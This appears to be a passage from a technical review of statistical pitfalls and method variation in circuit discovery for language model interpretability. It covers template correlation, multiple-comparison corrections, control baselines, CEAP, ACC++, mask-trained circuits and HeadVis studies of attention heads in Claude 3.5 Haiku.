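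These numbers are modest. With the variation that Méloux and colleagues found for exact scores, an average over 1,000 independent prompts would have a margin of error of about 3 per cent. A circuit can still change, because the search uses continuous scores to decide whether to include each edge. Suppose two edges compete for the last place in a circuit, with true mean scores of 0.10 and 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.05 each. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.005, and if their errors are independent, the weaker edge scores higher in about 8 per cent of samples. An edge with a mean of 0.30 would almost never be displaced.

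Averages over many components stabilise with far fewer prompts than individual scores do. In one of Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, the overall error reduction from their correction was close to its final value after 10 to 15 prompts, but 15 prompts may still be too few to rank the model's 384 heads. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that, in image models, the overlap between circuits from repeated searches rose steadily with the number of examples.

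### Prompts that share a template

The formula assumes independent prompts, but most studies generate many prompts from a few templates. If a template makes a head's effect unusually large, it does so in all of its prompts, and filling the slots with more names won't average this out. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between effects within a template, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

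effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a researcher uses ten templates to draw conclusions about a task in general, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 adds almost no precision. The correction for shared templates isn't needed if the claim is only about those ten templates, because all 1,000 prompts then count as separate samples.

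An ordinary bootstrap treats related prompts as independent, which makes the margin of error too small. Resampling whole groups of related prompts corrects this. Mazaheri resampled passages of text instead of single prompts in another experiment, where five prompts shared each passage. A researcher with ten templates would draw ten templates with replacement and keep all the prompts from each, although ten groups give only a rough idea of the spread. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) instead analyses each template separately, because different templates can give different circuits.

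### Testing a thousand heads

A significance test gives each head a p-value, the probability of getting an average effect at least as far from zero as the one measured if the head's true average effect were zero. At a cut-off of 0.05, about 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would pass by chance alone, so if 70 heads passed, most of them could be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, here to about 0.00005. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it misses many real effects. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Every head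 up to the last one below its limit passes. An example with five heads:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | No correction | Bonferroni (0.01) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

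The limit on false discoveries holds on average over many studies, so a particular list may exceed it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which controls false discoveries among learned features with a different method, describes its result as at most 10 per cent false among 129 discoveries, although the 10 per cent limit applies only to the expected share. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires tests that are independent or positively related in certain ways, and effects measured on the same prompts may not meet this requirement.

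A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. If a head's effect has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across prompts, then with 10,000 prompts the mean is ten standard errors from zero. With enough prompts, nearly every head would pass a significance test, so a researcher also needs to set a minimum effect size, preferably before seeing the scores.

### Choosing heads on one set and measuring them on another

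The highest scores in a sweep tend to be too high, because a head can reach the top partly by luck. Suppose all 1,024 heads have a true effect of zero and each average has a standard error of 0.01. The highest average will typically be about 0.03, but the expected score for that head on new prompts is still zero.

Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another keeps selection from inflating the reported effects. Huang chose the five highest-scoring heads on 100 prompts, and on the other 100 those heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412. A researcher who tests only 20 heads on the second set also has to correct for just 20 comparisons instead of 1,024.

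Splitting the data in half makes each margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. If both halves contain the same templates, the second half can't show whether the result depends on their wording, so it is better to reserve whole templates for the second half.

### Which average to report

The mean, the median and the mean absolute effect can rank heads differently:

| Head | Effects on five prompts | Mean | Median | Mean absolute effect |
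|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The median leaves out head B's large effect on one prompt in five. This is useful if the value of 1 comes from a faulty prompt, but not if the head handles a particular kind of sentence. The mean can also be multiplied by the number of prompts to give the total change in the logit difference.

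Combining scores by median instead of by sum (equivalent to the mean) changed some of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found. In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, EAP-IG gave the same 20 edges either way. On Greater-Than in the instruction-following Llama model, the sum gave 16 edges and the median 10. The overlaps of these two circuits with the reference circuit imply that they share at most three edges.

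An absolute average shows that head C is active, even though its positive and negative effects cancel in a signed average. But taking absolute values also makes noise look like an effect. If a head has no effect and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute effect will be about 0.08, however many prompts the researcher adds. Reporting the signed mean with the standard deviation avoids this problem and still shows that head C's effects vary widely.

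### Averages of ratios

The normalised effect is a ratio, and calculating it for each prompt pair before averaging can go badly wrong if the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences is small for some pairs:

| Prompt pair | Effect | Gap | Effect/gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −5 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 | −1.4 |

The average of the ratios is −1.4, which suggests that the head strongly opposes the right answer, but dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 1.3/3.7 = 0.35. The model hardly distinguishes the two prompts in pair 3, so there was almost no behaviour to restore, yet that pair determines the average of the ratios. If that pair's gap were −0.1, its ratio would be +5 and the average would change sign.

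Dividing one average by the other is therefore usually safer. It gives more weight to prompt pairs with large gaps and requires recalculating both averages for each bootstrap resample. Discarding pairs with small gaps also stabilises the ratios, but the result then describes only the prompts on which the model responds clearly to the change.

### Random heads and untrained models

An effect that holds up on new prompts may still be no larger than the effect of other heads. Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, which lowered the log-probability by 0.029 on average. Early layers often matter for any task, and four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets with as many heads from each layer as the chosen set. These averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached the chosen heads' 0.412. Huang calculated each set's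 score by averaging single-head effects, so the comparison doesn't cover what happens when all five heads are missing at once.

A comparison with random sets of heads also tested whether the effect was specific to copying. Zeroing the chosen heads hurt performance more on copying than on simple addition, but 7.8 per cent of the random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 prompts per task, that share rose to 27.4 per cent. The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter about as much for other tasks.

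Comparing a chosen set of heads with a single random set is not enough, because random sets vary widely in score. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards that part. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, even when they had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. With R random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.09 for 10 sets and 0.048 for 20. None of the twelve chosen sets beat its layer-matched random sets on this test, although the ranking used to choose them was almost identical in both halves of the data. When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped heads from attending to the image, doing so to two of the chosen sets caused far more damage than doing so to any of 250 random sets.

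Matching control heads to the chosen heads by layer is hard when the chosen set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads, including most of the heads in some late layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a separate control set, so the control had to reuse some of the chosen ones.

Another control is to run the same analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. This model has not learned the task, so any circuit found in it is a false positive. In a 2009 brain-imaging study, Craig Bennett and colleagues found apparent activity in a dead salmon when they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability methods are prone to similar errors.

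An untrained model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, so the gap between its outputs on the two is close to zero and normalised effects are meaningless. The researcher has to compare effects in logits instead, or count how many heads pass the significance test. Passing this control is weak evidence for a particular head, because most heads in a trained model may have larger effects than those in an untrained one. Random heads from the same layers of the trained model are a stricter comparison.

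## The same task in different wordings, and different circuits that do the same work

An average over many templates can be precise without describing how a model handles any one of them. Suppose a head has a normalised effect of 0.4 on every prompt from one template and 0 on every prompt from another. If half the prompts come from each template, the head's average effect is 0.2, which is wrong for both templates. If three quarters come from the first template, the average rises to 0.3, although the model hasn't changed. The average is a fair summary only if the model handles all wordings of the task the same way.

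### Two groups of agreement sentences

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines subject–verb agreement with prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. It selects a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small and compares every pair, whereas most studies average edge scores over many prompts before selecting a circuit. The prompts fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

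The sentence patterns suggest a possible reason. After "The teachers that the parent", the verb has to agree with the last word, so the noun's number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. After "The teacher from the parents", the verb has to agree with an earlier noun, so an attention head has to bring that noun's number forward to this position, past a nearer noun with a different number.

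A circuit found on one kind of sentence can fail on another. The paper took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07 and the senators circuit scored −0.22. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. Transfer worked much better in the other direction. On the senators prompt, the teachers circuit scored 0.26 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.34.

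The borrowed circuit may have done very little, which is a simpler explanation for its negative score than the paper's claim that it pushed the model the wrong way. In this test, every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that transmitted nothing useful would therefore leave the model favouring the plural and get a negative score.

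The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. This would follow if each new template produced a new circuit, but here the templates fell into only two groups, and a researcher could study both. Circuits also varied by template on the Mary and John task and on Greater-Than, though they didn't always form separate groups. On Greater-Than, where the "templates" differ in a digit of the year, the circuits for the digits 1 to 9 formed a continuum.

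The paper also tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, makes a model use one circuit for all templates. It compared how small models trained on computer code did two tasks, choosing a closing quotation mark and continuing a line after "else" or "elif". When each circuit contained about 5 per cent of all edges, the average overlap between templates on the quotation-mark task was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model of similar quality. On the other task it was 0.39 in both. Sparse training didn't merge the circuits, but all these overlaps were far above the roughly 0.03 expected from two random sets of that size. How much circuits differ between templates depends on the task.

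### CEAP, a steadier way to score edges

Part of the variation between circuits comes from the scoring method. When EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, it gives every step the same weight, even if an edge's activation hardly moves in some steps and jumps in others. The paper's alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

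EAP-IG score = total change × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in the step × gradient in the step)

An example adapted from the paper's proof shows the difference:

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | Change × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The activation changes most while the output isn't responding to it. CEAP adds up the last column and gets 2/3, which is the edge's true contribution. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. If another edge has a steady gradient and a true contribution of 1, both methods score it correctly, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker edge above the stronger one. The paper proves that CEAP can't make this mistake when the output is a sum of separate branches. The later layers of a transformer combine their inputs in more complicated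 ways, so the proof doesn't cover a whole model.

The paper tested stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts and comparing the resulting circuits separately for each template. In models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more. The CEAP circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the full model's behaviour. CEAP therefore makes results more repeatable within a template but doesn't remove the differences between templates.

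### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can look good on average and terrible on a few prompts, which might suggest that those prompts use another mechanism. The paper traces most of the extreme scores to the measure itself:

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's response / model's response|

Here "response" means the change in the output score when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. If the model's response is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.3, the gap is 0.2 and the unfaithfulness is 0.4. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is 20.

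One agreement prompt in GPT-2 small scored about 20, even though its circuit had been selected for that prompt alone. Its score was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger one, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model. Across the prompts in this template, the worst scores tended to occur where the model hardly responded, even though the plain gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there.

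Division explains only part of this. When the model responds strongly, its most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the minor ones change little. Minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the total on a prompt with a weak response, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of that total. As with normalised effects, it is safer to add up the responses over all prompts before dividing, and the paper recommends this.

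### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace why each head attends where it does on a single prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one ordinary run of the model, with no patching and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the score that a head computes, before the softmax, for attention from one position to another:

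score = Σ σ_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x is the residual stream at the attending position and y is the stream at the position it attends to. The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k come from a standard decomposition of the head's query and key weights. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, the score splits further into contributions from each earlier component along each direction. Franco and colleagues treat each combination of component and direction as a possible signal.

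1. Choose a head that directly affects the answer and a position it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream into possible signals.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. These signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that wrote them.

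Using the attention weight after the softmax excludes signals that don't affect how the head distributes its attention. Suppose a head attends only to "Mary" and "John", with scores of 5 and 3. It then gives "Mary" 88 per cent of its attention. Removing a signal that adds 3 to both scores changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. Removing a signal that adds 2 to the score for "Mary" alone lowers the share for "Mary" to 50 per cent. Franco and colleagues compared this method with an earlier version that used a linear stand-in for the softmax. Their later version reduced the average circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small from 639 edges to 154.

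ACC++ explains where a head attends, not why the model gives its answer. A signal can be essential to where a head attends and still have little effect on the logits. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so it misses some earlier computation.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for Mary and John prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the opening names, then grouped the circuits by overlap. GPT-2 small had two clear groups, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M had many smaller groups that followed the wording, so the right way to divide the prompts depends on the model. Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders when they mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small, so their map combines its two groups.

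### The same head with different signals

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is in the circuits for both name orders, but the signals its query receives in one order point in roughly the opposite direction to those in the other. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal, based on the texts that activate it most. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this cue can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

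The descriptions are tentative. Only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B had a description that fitted the signal's own texts significantly better than random texts.

Franco and colleagues say the two name orders involve distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. But the opposite signals could also be two values of one variable, produced by a single mechanism that directs head 9.9 to the first name in one order and to the second name in the other. Wang and colleagues described the position signal as a variable that is either 1 or −1. The heads that mark the second item in a pair are better evidence for separate mechanisms, because they do this in only one of the two orders.

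Heads can also keep their role across languages while their signals change. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits shared many components, but they grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike (the correlation with a measure of syntactic distance was 0.83). That correlation comes from only six language pairs, and each language appears in three of them.

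Head-level patching would miss these differences. If a head has a normalised effect of 0.4 in both English and French, you can't tell from the scores whether it received the same signal in both languages.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

Circuits with different edges may still do the same work. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing only how common the words in a prompt are in the model's training data. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so the correct next word is the target. The researchers drew three sets of prompts from each of four word-frequency bands and three from a mixed control, then searched for a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. To find each circuit, they removed edges one at a time if doing so hardly changed the model's output.

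| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency had a real but small effect on which edges the search selected. Most of the variation also appeared between repeated searches on the same frequency band. Although the circuits' edges overlapped little, each circuit worked almost as well on other bands as on its own.

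In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones, a large difference that the averages don't show. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. So a circuit can fail to transfer because it is too small, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both sets of prompts. It helps to test transfer in both directions and with circuits of similar size.

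Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked for a core of edges shared across conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges selected in all five conditions achieved only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Including every edge selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in all four models above 70 million parameters. When a model has several routes for the same information, each search may keep a different one, so requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is too strict.

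Edges that appeared in only one band weren't specialised for it. Adding them to the strict core in Pythia-1.4B raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. This small advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but that is weak evidence because most of the models then performed close to chance.

The main heads were more stable than the edges. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the earlier target word were in the strict core. Many of the edges found in only one band involved heads that attended mostly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. The list of copying heads may therefore stay the same across conditions even when the list of edges changes.

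Testing a circuit by its heads can also overstate how well it works, because keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component lets information flow along connections that the search had removed. This raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B. Passing such a test shows that the selected components are enough when all their connections work, but it doesn't show which connections the model needs.

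### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their method on ten small transformers. These were trained either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Seven of the models learned to do both. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

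The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79. Accuracy was almost 100 per cent on a circuit's own rule and 58 per cent on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50 per cent. These results make the successful transfer between frequency bands more convincing. But a division between attention and MLP layers is easy to detect, and the same tests might miss a change from one group of heads to another.

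In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but the model could still have computed it differently in each band.

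When the researchers repeated the transfer tests on agreement sentences, edges specific to one band gave other bands 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit they gave their own. This is consistent with the two groups in GPT-2 small, because all these sentences followed one pattern, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Changing the pattern may change what the heads have to do, but changing only the frequency of the words doesn't.

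### Does a trained mask find a mechanism or build one?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small that each gave the right answer on every test prompt. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found the circuits by training a mask, a set of adjustable switches that keep or remove each edge, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Training rewards a mask for right answers, for using few edges and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. For the second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Removed edges carry zero, so each circuit has to work without any information from the rest of the model.

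Chen and colleagues conclude that a model supports many separate mechanisms for one task, all already active in normal use. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, circuits with little overlap should exist. If each edge contributes a roughly fixed amount to the answer, a model with tens of thousands of edges has an enormous number of subsets with nearly the same total. Any subset that scores the right name far enough above the alternatives gives the same answer as the full model.

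Because there are so many subsets of edges to choose from, training may assemble a working circuit from edges that do something else in the full model. The accuracy test is also lenient, since a circuit passes if it scores the right name above the wrong one, even if its other outputs differ greatly from the model's.

The smallest circuit in the study has three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. In the full model, however, head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head that makes the right answer less likely.

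A likely explanation is that the mask changes what the head does. Nothing from the prompt reaches 10.7's queries or keys, so it should spread its attention evenly across positions. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" gets twice the attention and the head suppresses it more. "Mary" then scores higher, whichever name came first. Checking the head's attention in the masked model would test this. If this explanation is right, training has produced a procedure that solves the task but isn't the one the unmasked model uses.

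The effect of removing these edges from the full model is harder to explain. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher when Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three, but fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two. Removing just one edge breaks the chain, so breaking the chain can't explain the fall.

How much circuits vary also depends on the training objective. With Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when the objective was to favour the right name, and 0.34 when it was to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some of the variation therefore arises because many different circuits can favour the right name. Matching every probability is a stricter objective, but it may also keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing the name.

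The circuits also share a common core. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, each circuit had only about 3 per cent of the model's edges. Across all the searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 11 appeared in every circuit even though the penalty discouraged overlap. Twenty random sets the same size as these circuits would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 shared edges alone were more than 90 per cent accurate.

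When Chen and colleagues barred the three-edge chain, they couldn't find a circuit that did the whole task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but they found working circuits when they trained on one name order at a time. This might mean that each order has its own mechanism, as the groups in GPT-2 small suggest. But with only one order, the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit could pass by copying the name in that place without detecting that the other name is repeated. Testing the circuit on the other order would reveal this shortcut.

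A useful control would be to train a mask that makes the model choose the repeated name, which the full model almost never does. If that mask also reached high accuracy, a trained circuit's accuracy would be weak evidence of how the model works. Activation patching is less prone to this problem because it doesn't optimise anything for the right answer, but it can still put a head in a state that never occurs in normal use.

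### Near-zero overlap and 0.80 overlap

Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, while *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found almost no overlap between the circuits for its two groups of agreement sentences. Several differences in study design could explain the gap.

The most important difference is probably when each study averaged. Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over each whole dataset, selected one circuit per dataset, and compared those circuits. Suppose half the prompts in every dataset use edges A and B and the other half use C and D. The circuit selected for each dataset can then contain all four edges, so the overlap between datasets is 1. But two prompts from different halves have an overlap of 0, and no prompt uses the full four-edge circuit. Averaged circuits can therefore overlap heavily even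 when different prompts use separate mechanisms.

The studies also differ in which tasks they reworded. Méloux and colleagues' figure of 0.80 covers only Greater-Than and the Mary and John task. The values range from 0.64 for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.89 for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Paraphrasing "Mary and John went to the store" may not change what the heads have to compute, whereas the agreement patterns change which noun determines the verb and how far that noun is from the verb.

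Circuit size may matter too. For agreement in GPT-2 small, most configurations Méloux and colleagues tried gave a single-edge circuit, whereas the circuits for the sentences about senators and teachers had over 700 edges. We can't tell from a single-edge circuit whether the routes leading to that edge differ. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the near-zero overlap. Scores from single prompts are noisier than averages, but noise should also have lowered the overlap within each group, which stayed substantial.

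A researcher could settle much of this by using the agreement patterns to build some datasets that each contain a single pattern and others that mix them all, then searching for circuits of equal size with the same method. If circuits from the mixed datasets overlapped heavily but circuits from different single-pattern datasets did not, that would mean averaging had hidden the two groups. High overlap in both cases would suggest that most of the difference came from selecting circuits on single prompts.

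### Tests for shared and separate mechanisms

Three tests on the same heads can help to tell the possible explanations apart:

| Explanation | Head scores in each template | Heads chosen on one template and tested on another | Signals swapped between templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, with several equivalent edges | Similar | Work | Have the same effect as within a template |
| The same heads with different signals | Similar | Work | Have a weaker or different effect |
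| Different heads | Different | Fail | Have little effect |

Scoring each template separately takes no extra runs if the researcher has stored the effect for every prompt, but it does need enough prompts in each template. Different scores don't prove that the mechanisms differ, since self-repair may hide more of a head's effect in one template than in another.

For a transfer test, the researcher chooses heads on one template, ablates all the other heads and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains on a second template. Repeating the test with heads chosen on the second template shows how high the result could be, and using random heads from the same layers gives a baseline. Fifteen templates give 225 combinations, but each needs only ordinary runs of the model, not a new search. Repeating the test with only the selected edges would show whether success depended on connections that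 the search had rejected.

Swapping activations is the most informative of the three tests because it can distinguish signals that pass through the same head. Templates differ in length, so the researcher must match positions by their role, such as the last token or the second mention of the subject. The researcher should also make the swap before the model has computed the answer, for example at the query of head 9.9 rather than in the residual stream of the last layer.

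Suppose a researcher takes this query from the sentence about Jack and Kelly, where the correct name comes second, and inserts it into "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If both wordings use the same position signal, head 9.9 should attend more to "John". The logit difference should also fall by about as much as it does when the query comes from a sentence in the same template with the names reversed. If the head attends to neither name, the signal from one wording doesn't work in the other, even though 9.9 may have the same score in both.

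## Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku studied on ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, across ordinary text to see what the heads do outside prompts written for one task. Two of the heads they chose already had labels, each from a study of a single task. One of these heads does three unrelated jobs, and its label covered only one of them. The other may do a single job, but its label described that job too narrowly.

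### What HeadVis computes

HeadVis is an interactive display of results computed in advance over a large sample of text. In the public version of the code, Anthropic's *headvis*, a script prepares each head in four steps:

1. Run the model on the texts and record how much attention the head pays from each token to each earlier one.
2. Summarise these weights in a few metrics, such as how much attention goes to the previous token and how widely the head spreads its attention.
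3. Rank the texts by the head's strongest attention weight, divide them into ten groups, and keep examples from each group.
4. Project the head's query, key and output vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA).

Keeping examples from all ten groups is useful because the strongest examples may all show only one of a head's functions. The script ignores attention to the first token, which many heads attend to by default.

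These steps don't measure how much a head's output affects the model's predictions, so they complement patching scores rather than replace them. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) published the same displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so a researcher who finds a high-scoring head in one of those models can look up what it does on other text.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

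Attention weights show where a head attends but not why. To investigate why, HeadVis uses a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) that splits a head's attention score, before the softmax, into contributions from pairs of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as "this is a correct answer". Researchers find features by training a separate network to rebuild each vector in the stream from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary in HeadVis has 10 million entries.

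Let x be the stream at the attending position (the query side) and y the stream at the position it attends to (the key side):

x = Σ a_i f_i + remainder

y = Σ b_j f_j + remainder

score = Σ a_i b_j (f_i · W f_j) + terms involving the remainders

Here the f's are feature directions, a_i and b_j are how active each feature is, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the last sum is how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The remainders contain a constant bias and whatever the features don't capture. Franco and colleagues split attention scores along directions taken from each head's own weights, whereas here all heads share one dictionary of features, which makes heads easier to compare.

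In a poem, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would attend to whatever followed an earlier "gleam", but the word hasn't appeared before. The head's strongest pair of features matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so it differs only in its rule for where to attend. The feature pairs reveal this behaviour, which HeadVis's induction score misses because it counts exact repeats of tokens.

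The method explains attention scores but does not fully explain attention weights. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such effects.

They also encountered self-repair. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To prevent this completion, they removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that when those patterns are not fixed, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally".

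### Line breaks, years and long words

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They took ordinary prose and inserted line breaks at widths from 15 to 150 characters. To continue such a text, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Some early heads measure the width by attending from each line break to the one before it.

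On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that one of these line-width heads has two other jobs:

| Job | The head attends from | To |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | A line break | The previous line break |
| Joining the parts of a year | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Joining the parts of a long word | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The model receives each such year or word as two tokens. The three jobs account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. The head's query, key and output vectors also form a separate cluster for each job, which suggests that the jobs differ inside the head and not just in the tokens. But PCA keeps only the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that affect attention, so Luger and colleagues use the clusters to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

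Even in this clear case, the range of years the head responds to is unexplained. The feature pairs for years match "the current token is 1" with the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had indicated this limit. Luger and colleagues also haven't split the head into three separate heads and checked that these reproduce the original, which would be the most direct evidence that it has three jobs.

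A researcher who switched this head off to change how the model breaks lines might also disrupt the other two jobs.

### The city that doesn't belong

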